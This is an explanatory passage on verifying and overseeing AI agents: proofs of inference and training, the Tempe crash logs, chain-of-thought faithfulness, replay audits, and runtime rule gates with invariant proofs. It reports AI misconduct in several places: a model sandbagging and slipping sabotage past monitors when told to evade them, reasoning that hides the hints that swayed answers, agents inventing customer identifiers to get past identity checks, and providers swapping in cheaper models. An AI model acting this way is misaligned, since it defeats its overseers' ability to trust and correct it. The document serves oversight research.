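The formula assumes that each check always recognises a false output. If a check does so only half the time, the probability that 300 checks catch at least one false output falls from 95% to about 78%. A check that wrongly fails 1% of honest outputs would also produce about three false alarms in 300 checks.

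The provider must also commit to its outputs before it learns which ones the verifier will check. Karvonen and colleagues warn that with spot checks at a temperature of zero, which need no shared seed, a provider could run the right model for the temperature-zero requests and a cheaper one for everything else.

Sampling can also reduce the computation needed to check a single output. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider puts the model's internal values in a Merkle tree and reveals only a sampled path through the network. For a model with 7 billion parameters, committing to the values took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zkLLM proof took 388 seconds. The method is faster because it leaves most of the computation unchecked. If half the pieces that could be sampled are wrong, twenty independent checks will almost certainly find an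 error, but a provider that changed only the final choice of token would probably escape detection.

### Verifying how a model was trained

The shop may also want evidence that its model came from the stated data and training program. Publishing both isn't enough. Hatta (2026) explains in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that the final weights also depend on random draws, software versions and hardware, so even a complete release may not let others rebuild them exactly.

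In proof-of-learning, proposed in 2021, the trainer saves intermediate versions of the weights and the order of the data. A verifier repeats some of the steps between two versions and checks that the result is close enough. Accepting approximate matches makes cheating possible. In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh removed the need for this tolerance by rounding intermediate results in a controlled way. The drawback, according to Badash and colleagues, is that the trainer must store a large number of rounding decisions.

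More recent methods work mainly for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or for smaller models. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) compares two of them. AFTUNE records fine-tuning and repeats parts of it in protected hardware, which adds 14% to 83% overhead. VFT produces zero-knowledge proofs at 16.8 seconds per training step, so 10,000 steps would take almost two days. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Proving 512 tokens of training took up to 131 seconds, plus a little over two minutes per billion parameters to commit to the weights. Training a large model from scratch involves trillions of tokens, so a complete proof of it is still far from practical.

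### A true record of a wrong decision

Even a perfect proof establishes only which computation took place. It could show that the stated model read the prompt for call c4 and requested a $100 refund. The proof would be just as valid if the customer had broken the lamp and lied about it, or if the order record contained the wrong price. Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool results from what FlashProve-Next proves. A signature from the payment company or the delivery firm would show where a result came from, but the delivery firm could still have delivered the lamp to the wrong house. Similarly, a proof of training can't show that the data were accurate or that the model learned to treat customers fairly.

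## From what the system did to why it did it

A proof that a particular model requested a $100 refund on order 4417 doesn't explain why. People who ask for an agent's "decision path" may mean its sequence of actions, the rules and inputs that determined its decision, or the computation inside the model.

A log can contain the whole sequence of actions: the agent looked up the order, read the policy, obtained approval and paid.

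A log can also contain policy version 7 and the customer's message, but it can't show that the agent requested approval because of the policy. That is a claim about what the agent would have done under a different policy. An engineer can often settle such a claim about ordinary code by reading the code, but has to run tests to settle one about a model.

An operator that has a model's weights can record or recompute every number in the model's computation. But a large model performs billions of operations for each token, and the numbers have no labels, so a reviewer could learn almost nothing by reading the record.

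### The Tempe crash

Investigators can establish much more from a log when the software's intermediate states are readable, as in the investigation of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. An automated system was driving, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

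The software used radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to label each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its label. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally continue along it. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

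The NTSB's timeline shows how the software labelled the woman:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
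| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was walking across the road, but the software didn't predict this. Each time it relabeled her, it discarded the earlier positions that would have shown her moving sideways. When it kept a label long enough to use her positions again, it assumed she would travel along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would.

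At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, this was no longer possible, and the software recognised an emergency. Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second in emergencies, because it might otherwise brake hard for false alarms. Uber had also limited its braking to 7 metres per second squared. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and moving at 19.3 metres per second, so stopping in time would have required

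$$\frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 22} \approx 8.5 \text{ metres per second squared}$$

After the one-second delay, the software still didn't brake as hard as its limit allowed, because Uber hadn't designed it to brake that hard just to reduce the force of an unavoidable collision. Instead, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The safety driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

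These records showed that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and had reported no sensor failures, which ruled out the simplest explanation, that the sensors had missed her. The investigators could point to three design decisions: the software made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk, discarded earlier positions, and delayed braking. Uber later changed all three.

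Other records contradicted the safety driver, who said she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet had logged no interaction for 19 minutes. A camera showed her looking down from six seconds before impact until about one second before, and records from her phone showed it was streaming a video. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

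Uber supplied the driving data, so the investigators checked the car's recorded movements against data from Volvo, which had built the car. They found the two consistent. They couldn't use Volvo's data to confirm the labels, because Uber's system had switched off Volvo's collision avoidance.

Uber had divided the software into stages, which helped investigators because each stage passed on a result in terms people understand, such as "bicycle" or "stationary". If a single network had turned camera images directly into steering commands, the log would have contained only images and commands, with no labels to follow. The timeline still doesn't show why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. Explaining that would require examining the computation that produced the label.

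### Written reasoning

Language models don't pass labels like these between fixed stages, but many write out reasoning before they answer or act. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and models trained to produce long ones reasoning models. Before call c3, the refund agent might write, "The policy requires approval above $50, so I should ask." The model produces this sentence token by token like any other text, and the sentence may leave out what determined the action, even though it looks like the explanation a reviewer wants.

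Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish three questions about a model's chain of thought: whether anyone can see it, whether it reflects the computation behind the answer (faithfulness), and whether a reader can use it to detect a particular problem (monitorability). They argue that evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

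A common test of faithfulness adds something to the prompt that changes the answer, then checks whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples rearranged so that the right answer was always (A). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the favoured option but never mentioned the rearrangement. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

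Reasoning models write much more, so they might also disclose more. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to questions and checking whether the model disclosed the hint when it switched to the suggested answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises the disclosure rate as less than 20%, although it varied by model and kind of hint.

An agent gets much of its information from tools rather than from the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the source matters. They asked 15 models with public weights about subjects such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and put the same evidence of the user's leaning in either the user's message or a tool result. They counted an answer only if the model had taken no firm position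 without this evidence.

Let $F$ be the share of answers that followed the user's leaning, and $R$ the share of those answers for which the reasoning recorded a decision to do so. The share of answers that followed the leaning without recording the decision is then

$$U = F(1-R)$$

If half the answers follow the leaning and the reasoning records the decision in 60% of those, $U$ is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. In all 15 models, $U$ was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the evidence came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. Gema and colleagues then instructed the models to attribute each piece of information to its source. This narrowed the gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models disclosed less about evidence in the user's message.

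AI models judged the answers and the reasoning. The rates differed between two judges, but the overall pattern was the same. The refund agent learns about the order and the policy through tools, so tests that put hints in the user's message may overestimate how much its reasoning discloses.

The newest models don't seem to be improving in this respect. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When told to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. It stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors.

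### What written reasoning is worth as evidence

There are still good reasons to keep the reasoning text. If a problem is too hard for a model to solve in one go, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later, so the text is part of the computation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well.

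The text can also contain mistakes that a reviewer can check against the log. Suppose the refund agent writes, "Staff member 12 has already approved this," and then pays without approval. The log shows that no approval had arrived, so the agent's mistake is a likely explanation for the payment, which the reviewer can then test.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* describes "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* notes that models sometimes make an error in the written steps of a mathematics problem and still give the right answer. A strong model can probably choose between paying a refund and asking for approval without writing anything, so there is less reason to expect its text to reflect how it made that choice.

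Written reasoning may also become less useful for monitoring as models improve. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) measured how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they control what they write. Better base models could do more without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) could increase control over the text. Both are imperfect measures of monitorability, but Pachocki and colleagues conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

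Many operators see only a summary of the system's reasoning, because that is all the provider releases. Li and colleagues warn that a summary may leave out hesitation and self-correction, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

An admission in the reasoning is therefore much better evidence than silence. Suppose a hint affects half of a model's answers, and the reasoning mentions it in 20% of those cases and never otherwise. If a reviewer finds no mention of the hint, the probability that it affected the answer is still

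$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.44$$

The silence has lowered the probability only from 50% to 44%.

### Changing one input

A reviewer can investigate which inputs affected an action without relying on the model's own account. The reviewer changes one recorded input, keeps everything else the same, runs the model again and checks whether the action changes.

In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent runs such experiments. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program with a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses to the original prompt, it stated that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the function actually returns 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, only 1 of 30 responses contained this error, which suggests that the original names caused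 the mistake.

In another case, a model invented a file name for a tool call because it had been instructed to respond with "NO other text". Without this instruction, the model pointed out that the file was missing. A complete investigation took 5 to 15 experiments and cost about $1 to $2.

For the refund agent, a reviewer could take the recorded prompt for call c3 and raise the approval limit in the policy from $50 to $150. If the agent requests approval in 29 of 30 runs with the original limit and in 2 of 30 with the new one, the limit caused the request. If it requests approval in 29 of 30 runs either way, something else probably caused the request.

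The reviewer needs access to the same model and an edit that changes only one thing. The result describes how the model usually responds, so it can make an explanation of one past action very likely but can't prove it.

Some researchers hope to find the reasons in the model's internal activity instead. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that translate this activity into words or labelled features. An AI model read a transcript and predicted whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually described both the input and the behaviour, but almost never stated that the input caused the behaviour.

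Li and colleagues studied a 14-billion-parameter model that looked for security flaws in code, and identified a pattern of activity associated with reporting a flaw. Removing this pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. This is some evidence that the pattern influenced the verdict, but it is far from a full explanation of the decision.

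### When an altered run leaves the recording

Changing an input and replaying the run can give an exact answer if only ordinary code has to run again. *CascadeLedger* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to detect software that reads information it shouldn't. It studies cascades, which send each question to a small, cheap model first and pay for a larger one only if necessary. The router, the code that makes this choice, mustn't use the correct answer or the larger model's output before paying for it. A router that did so could still leave a log that looks normal.

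The audit replays the router with the same visible information $s$ and the same random draws $\xi$, but replaces the hidden information $H$ with a different value $H'$. If the router $\pi$ uses only what it is allowed to see, its action must stay the same:

$$\pi(s, H; \xi) = \pi(s, H'; \xi)$$

In tests, the audit detected 99.8% of planted faults in which the router read hidden information without logging it, and raised no false alarms. The shop could use the same method to test whether its gate's refusals depend on the customer's address. However, a clean result covers only the hidden fields and alternative values the auditor tried.

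Hu and colleagues could complete every altered run because they had generated and stored the models' outputs beforehand. The refund agent has no such stored outputs, so if a higher limit makes it pay immediately instead of requesting approval, the recording contains no model response to its next prompt.

The method can be useful even with this limit. *RagHarnessDebugger*, which accepts only replays that stay within it, audits a system that answers questions about nondisclosure agreements and tries to repair its own answers by gathering more evidence. The audit, together with an analysis of known errors, guided a revision that reduced the rate at which repairs turned right answers into wrong ones from 5.3% to 0.9%.

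Outside the limit, the reviewer has to call the model again, as in Chronicle's partial replays, so the result is a sample of what might have happened, not a reconstruction.

The Tempe investigation had a similar limit. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a version of its software from September 2018. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said that this version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The recorded data are the right inputs only until the new version brakes, because braking would have changed the car's position and therefore what its sensors recorded. The new version also contained many changes, so the test can't show which of them changed the result.

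### Traces too long to read

A reviewer must first find a step worth testing. Lotz and Wenzel (2026) argue in *Research with AI Agents* that recorded reasoning is usually too long for people to review. If each step of a 200-step run adds 1,000 tokens, the trace contains roughly 150,000 words, which would take ten hours to read at 250 words a minute. Many operators therefore use AI models to read traces.

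Li and colleagues tested how well such models judge reasoning. A jury of three OpenAI models labelled analyses of possible security flaws in code as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury was given the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. On 59 analyses by one model, the jury matched the human label 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. Across analyses by three models, the jury labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect.

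In one case, the jury unanimously accepted a claim that null characters inside text would make a program reserve too little memory. The functions all stop at the same null character, so this can't cause the claimed overflow. When Li and colleagues required quoted evidence from the code, the jury instead labelled almost no analysis correct. A human expert who saw the same material agreed moderately well with the original human labels, so the task was difficult but possible. The newest models on the jury were from the GPT-5.4 family, and later ones may do better.

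Gema and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to detect whether a model had adapted its answer to the user's leaning. Given a randomly chosen adapted answer and a randomly chosen unadapted one, it would score the adapted one higher 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Letting it read the reasoning as well as the answer added only one or two percentage points when the leaning came from the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the leaning came from a tool.

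AI readers with error rates like these can help find passages worth checking, but they can't certify that a trace has no problems. Lotz and Wenzel see promise in tying each intermediate step to a named source, so that a person can check individual steps without reconstructing the whole line of reasoning. An operator can also plant known errors in some traces and count how many its AI reader misses.

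### Several contributing causes

When several agents contribute to a failure, changing one input at a time can give misleading results. Suppose a fraud-screening agent overlooks an earlier refund, the refund agent doesn't check for one, and the shop pays twice. Correcting either agent would have prevented the second payment, so this test identifies both as causes but doesn't rank them.

Suppose two screening agents overlook the earlier refund, and the shop pays if either of them clears the customer. If the reviewer corrects only one agent, the shop still pays, so testing one agent at a time finds no cause. The reviewer would have to correct both together. With ten agents, there are 1,023 combinations to test, and each may need many runs.

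*RagHarnessDebugger* mentions two methods for investigating failures. Who&When attributes a failure to one agent and one decisive step. DoVer edits a message or plan and counts the failure as debugged if the edit resolves it. But an edit that prevents a failure doesn't necessarily identify which agent caused it. For example, a payment cap would stop a second refund no matter which agent made the mistake.

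The Tempe crash also had several causes. An attentive driver would probably have avoided it or reduced its severity. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the car's original emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety management, the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors.

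This ranking depends on each party's duties as well as the sequence of events. NTSB investigations don't assign fault or legal liability. Similarly, the shop's audit record can show which agent cleared the customer and which one paid, but somebody has to decide which of them was responsible for checking earlier refunds.

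## Invariants: conditions that hold at every step

An investigation can explain why one run went wrong, but the shop also wants to know that its agent can never refund more than a customer paid, whatever the customer writes or the model does. Neither replay nor an audit can establish this, because both start from a run that has already happened.

The refund limit has to be an invariant, true in every state the system can reach. A system usually has far too many states to check one by one, so engineers prove an invariant by induction, in three parts:

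1. The condition is true in the starting state.
2. If it is true before a step, it is still true afterwards, for every step the system permits.
3. It implies the property the engineer wants.

The first two parts together show that the condition is true after one step, therefore after two, and so on. A condition that passes both is called inductive. Qin and colleagues used this method for the cache in Vosti.

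The method suits agents because the engineer doesn't have to predict what the model will do. Instead, the proof has to cover every action the harness would carry out, however unlikely the model is to propose it.

### The double refund

Suppose the customer who paid $100 asks for $60 back by chat and, a minute later, for another $60 by email. A separate run handles each request, and staff agree to both. The gate approves each refund and passes it to the payment company, which takes a few minutes to pay.

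Let $p$ be the amount the customer paid, $r$ the total refunded so far and $x$ the new request. The gate approves the request if $r + x \leq p$, which seems enough to keep $r \leq p$. The table also tracks $u$, the total that the gate has approved but the payment company hasn't yet paid.

| Event | Gate's check | Refunded ($r$) | Approved but unpaid ($u$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | $0 | $0 |
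| First request for $60 | 0 + 60 ≤ 100, approved | $0 | $60 |
| Second request for $60 | 0 + 60 ≤ 100, approved | $0 | $120 |
| First payment | – | $60 | $60 |
| Second payment | – | $120 | $0 |

Both requests pass because the gate checks them before either payment has changed $r$. In the next-to-last row, $r \leq p$ is still true, but paying the $60 already approved is a permitted step that makes it false, so the condition is not inductive.

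The repair is to count approved money as if it were already gone. The gate now approves a request only if $r + u + x \leq p$, and the engineer proves the stronger condition

$$r + u \leq p$$

At the start, $r$ and $u$ are both zero, so the condition is true. The other steps are:

- Approving $x$ raises the sum to $r + u + x$, which the gate has just checked.
- Paying $x$ adds $x$ to $r$ and subtracts it from $u$, so the sum stays the same.
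- Cancelling an approved refund lowers $u$ and therefore the sum.
- Looking up an order or sending a message changes neither number.

Since $u$ is never negative, $r \leq r + u \leq p$, which is the property the shop wanted. In the example, the gate refuses the second request because 0 + 60 + 60 is more than 100.

With the new check in place, $r \leq p$ is true in every state the system can reach, but it still isn't inductive. An engineer who assumes only $r \leq p$ must allow for a state with $60 refunded and $60 awaiting payment, where the next payment would break the limit. The system can never reach that state, but proving this requires the stronger condition. Finding a condition that every step preserves is often most of the work in such a proof.

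The proof also depends on two requirements that are easy to miss. Every amount must be positive, because a request for −$50 would lower $u$ to −$50, and the gate would then approve a refund of $150. The gate must also check the total and reserve the money in one indivisible operation. If two copies of the gate read $u = 0$ before either writes its reservation, the original fault returns.

### Safety and liveness

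Rules that require something to happen, such as paying every valid claim, need a different kind of proof from rules that forbid something, such as the refund limit. Alpern and Schneider (1985) made this distinction precise in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states (if a run ends, its last state repeats forever) and a property as a set of such sequences.

A safety property stipulates that some bad thing never happens. If a run $\sigma$ breaks it, there must be an identifiable point after which nothing can put it right. Writing $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of the run and $\beta$ for any continuation, $P$ is a safety property if

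$$\sigma \notin P \ \Rightarrow\ \exists i\ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

The refund limit is an invariant if the total must never exceed $100. If the shop refunds $120, it has broken the limit, even if it later recovers the money.

A liveness property stipulates that some good thing eventually happens. No finite beginning $\alpha$ can break it, because a suitable continuation always exists:

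$$\forall \alpha\ \exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \in P$$

"Every valid claim is eventually paid" is of this kind. Even if a customer has waited a year, the shop could still pay tomorrow.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "pay each valid claim exactly once" means "never pay it twice" and "eventually pay it". An engineer can prove the safety part by induction on an invariant. For the liveness part, the engineer typically looks for a quantity that keeps falling but can't fall forever, such as the number of retries left before the harness hands the claim to a person.

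### What a gate can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which rules a mechanism can enforce if it can only watch a system's steps and stop the system before a forbidden one. Such a mechanism can enforce only safety properties, because it can observe past steps but not future ones. For example, a gate of this kind can't enforce the rule that the shop eventually pays every valid claim. If the gate lets the run continue after a valid claim arrives, the run may still end without a payment, and if the gate stops the run before the shop pays, the claim will go unpaid.

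Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

Returning the reason for a refusal lets the agent try something else, but it doesn't extend the set of rules the gate can enforce. A gate that can also take actions itself can enforce more rules. For example, it could pay an overdue claim, though it would then need a way to decide which claims are valid.

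A gate can't enforce some safety properties either. "Answer every claim within two days" is a safety property, since a missed deadline can't be undone, but a gate can't stop time from passing. Schneider points out that a monitor can enforce a limit on the number of steps but not a limit in seconds, because it can prevent further steps.

Other rules concern more than a single run. Suppose the shop must not let a customer's postcode affect the decision. One refusal can't break this rule by itself, because whether the postcode mattered depends on what the agent would have done with a different postcode. Schneider makes the same argument about information leaks between parts of a program.

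| Rule for the refund agent | Type | What a gate can do |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds never exceed the price | Safety | Refuse the payment |
| Staff approve any refund above $50 before the agent pays it | Safety | Refuse until it finds the approval |
| The agent eventually pays every valid claim | Liveness | Nothing, if it can only refuse |
| The agent answers within two days | Safety, but depends on the clock | Warn staff before the deadline |
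| Postcode doesn't affect the decision | Comparison between runs | Hide the postcode from the model, which may still infer it |
| The agent never misleads a customer | Safety in form, but no program can reliably recognise a misleading message | Block particular phrases or send doubtful messages to a person |
| The agent is fair | No agreed formal statement | Enforce narrower rules that people have chosen to stand for fairness |

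Fairness is hard to state formally because people disagree about what it requires. One manager may want equal refusal rates in every district, and another may want equal claims treated equally. If genuine damage is more common in one district, the two rules conflict. An engineer can formalise either rule, but a proof won't show which one the shop should adopt.

Schneider's analysis also implies that forbidding more runs never breaks a safety rule, so a gate that refuses every refund never allows one over the limit. The share of violations prevented is therefore not very informative unless the tester also reports how much useful work the agent still did.

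### Rules for language-model agents

Agents that rely on the model alone often skip required steps. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tests whether agents establish every necessary condition before a consequential action. The best of ten combinations of model and harness succeeded in 67.2% of cases. It scored 97.7% on the one group of cases scored only by the final decision, but between 60% and 66% on the four groups where the scoring also covered the steps.

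*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives operators a small language for stating such conditions outside the model. Each rule has an event that triggers it, a list of conditions to check, and a response if all of them are true. The response can be to stop the agent, ask a person, take a fixed action or have a language model reconsider. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user. A shop could write a similar rule that stops `pay_refund` if the amount is above $50 and the record contains no approval.

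Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent, including a household robot agent and driving software. The robot agent received dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without rules, it completed up to 79% of them, depending on the hazard. With rules, it completed none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The driving software, with rules, obeyed the law in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken the law or got stuck.

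Wang and colleagues report that the rules caught over 90% of a coding agent's unsafe programs. Their counts by category show that the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent hadn't written the flaw it was asked to write. The researchers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless, so about one in six was a false alarm.

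Checking the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while the coding agent's runs averaged 25 seconds, so speed is not an obstacle. The safety results are harder to interpret, because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test. The results show that the language can express the necessary rules, but an operator would have to think of the hazards first.

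*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on rules about the sequence of actions, such as identifying a customer before opening an order. Its system, Agent-C, translates these rules into logic. Whenever the model proposes a tool call, a solver (a program that determines whether logical formulas can be true together) checks whether adding the call to the trace would break a rule. If it would, Agent-C makes the model choose again. With open models, Agent-C can do this before the model has finished writing the call's arguments.

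The tests used simulated customers of a shop and an airline:

| Model | Guard | Followed the rules | Completed the task within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 77.4% | 71.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | None | 83.7% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 70.6% |

With open models, average compliance was 38% without a guard, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Software that checks every call against the rules should achieve perfect compliance. Completed tasks also rose, which is more informative because a gate could have reached 100% compliance by refusing everything. An agent that has to choose again may identify the customer first and then finish the job.

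Some rules depend on where information came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which records every message, tool call and result in a graph that links each event to those that may have influenced it. One policy blocks an email to an outsider if the links lead back to both an untrusted document and a secret file, even though neither the email nor any single earlier step is forbidden by itself. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in what an agent reads, FORGE stopped about as many attacks as a stricter method of tracking information, and the agents completed substantially more tasks.

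*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports the least encouraging results. It tested two small models in 2,970 simulated conversations with shop and airline customers. The verifier intercepted up to 94% of actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking the rules. After the verifier refused an action, the agents recovered in at most 21% of cases. Verification also multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8.

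These figures conflict with those for Agent-C less than they seem to. The models were much weaker, and the verifier was the same language model as the agent, working from written instructions. After three failed attempts, the software also accepted the model's last proposal so that the conversation could continue. An induction proof would fail for this gate because the gate permits a step that breaks the rule.

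In many of the violations, the agents used invented customer identifiers to get past the identity check. A rule that requires only an identifier before the lookup would allow this. Agent-C's version also requires that the lookup succeed and that the customer it finds own the order.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and finds that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, although its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. It rates the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main claims, each of which rests on one or two studies. The direction of these results is probably more reliable than the percentages.

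### Checking the network itself

A gate does not examine the model itself, but engineers can also try to prove something about the network directly, usually by calculating the range of outputs that a range of inputs can produce. In the small example of token scores, the score of `lookup_order` was twice the first input plus the second. If the first input can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1 and the second anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the score must lie between 2.2 and 2.8. If the same calculation shows that the other three scores stay below 2.2, it proves that `lookup_order` has the highest score for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

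The ranges become too wide in deep networks because the simple method doesn't track how numbers are related. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, it puts $x - x$ between −1 and 1, even though the answer is always 0. In many networks, each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, so an exact method can treat the two cases separately. But 300 such units have up to $2^{300}$ combinations, which is far too many to check one by one. Refinements of these methods have worked on small networks with a few inputs, such as those that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions.

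*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, calls proofs about a whole system before it runs impractical if the system contains a large language model. It recommends monitoring such a system while it runs.

Proofs face two difficulties besides size. It isn't obvious which inputs a proof should cover, because a category such as "every message from a customer with a broken lamp" doesn't correspond to a range of numbers. The property also has to be true. If a model skips the approval once in 10,000 cases, no tool can prove that it never does.

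### Stating the rule and describing the world

A common objection is that proving a property is easier than stating the right one and describing the world correctly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) observes that the guarantees of existing gates depend on the policy being correct, but most policies begin as ordinary language in prompts and regulations.

Language models are unreliable at translating into formal languages. On one benchmark cited by Dantas and colleagues, only 24.8% to 34.2% of their translations of descriptions into a formal planning language had the right meaning. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules, one rule prevented spills by banning pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. Kamath and colleagues are more optimistic about models translating rules into Agent-C's language, which is much narrower.

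Experts make mistakes of this kind too. The shop policy in Kamath and colleagues' tests allows a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card on the customer's account. Their formal rule accepts the original method or any payment method with "gift_card" in its name, so it would allow a refund to somebody else's gift card unless the refund tool also checks the owner.

The description of the world can be wrong even if the rule is right. The proof about $r + u$ assumes that all refunds pass through the gate, but a colleague may refund $40 by phone. It also assumes that a cancelled refund stays unpaid. If the payment company is slow to reply and the harness cancels the reservation, the payment may still go through, and the gate will approve a second refund. The harness should cancel the reservation only after the company confirms that it hasn't paid. Schneider warns of a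 similar problem with a rule against sending messages, because a system may have many ways to send one and the engineer has to find them all.

Another weakness of rules about the past is that they depend on the record. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which applies formal monitors to recorded attacks, concludes that enforcing such rules requires a trustworthy account of where information came from.

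The objection is right that a proof moves trust from the model to the rule and its assumptions. For the refund limit, this is a large improvement because the rule fits on one line, an accountant can read it, and the shop can compare the gate's total with the payment company's ledger. For fairness, almost all the difficulty is in stating the rule, and a proof adds little until people have agreed on one.

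An engineer also learns more from a failed proof than the objection implies. The engineer discovers the double refund as soon as they ask whether paying an approved refund preserves $r \leq p$, without having to imagine two customers' requests overlapping in time.

### When AI writes the proof

Writing a long proof like Vosti's also used to be a serious obstacle, but the effort required is falling fast. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

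No person could read such a proof, but verifying it didn't require that. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's standard mathematical library. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement, and several checkers accepted the proof within about a day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one of them took just under 28 minutes.

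An operator can divide the work in the same way, with an AI model writing the proof that a gate preserves its invariant and a small checker confirming it, so the operator doesn't have to trust the model. Few companies could have afforded proofs of the whole harness and payment code before, but such proofs may become routine.

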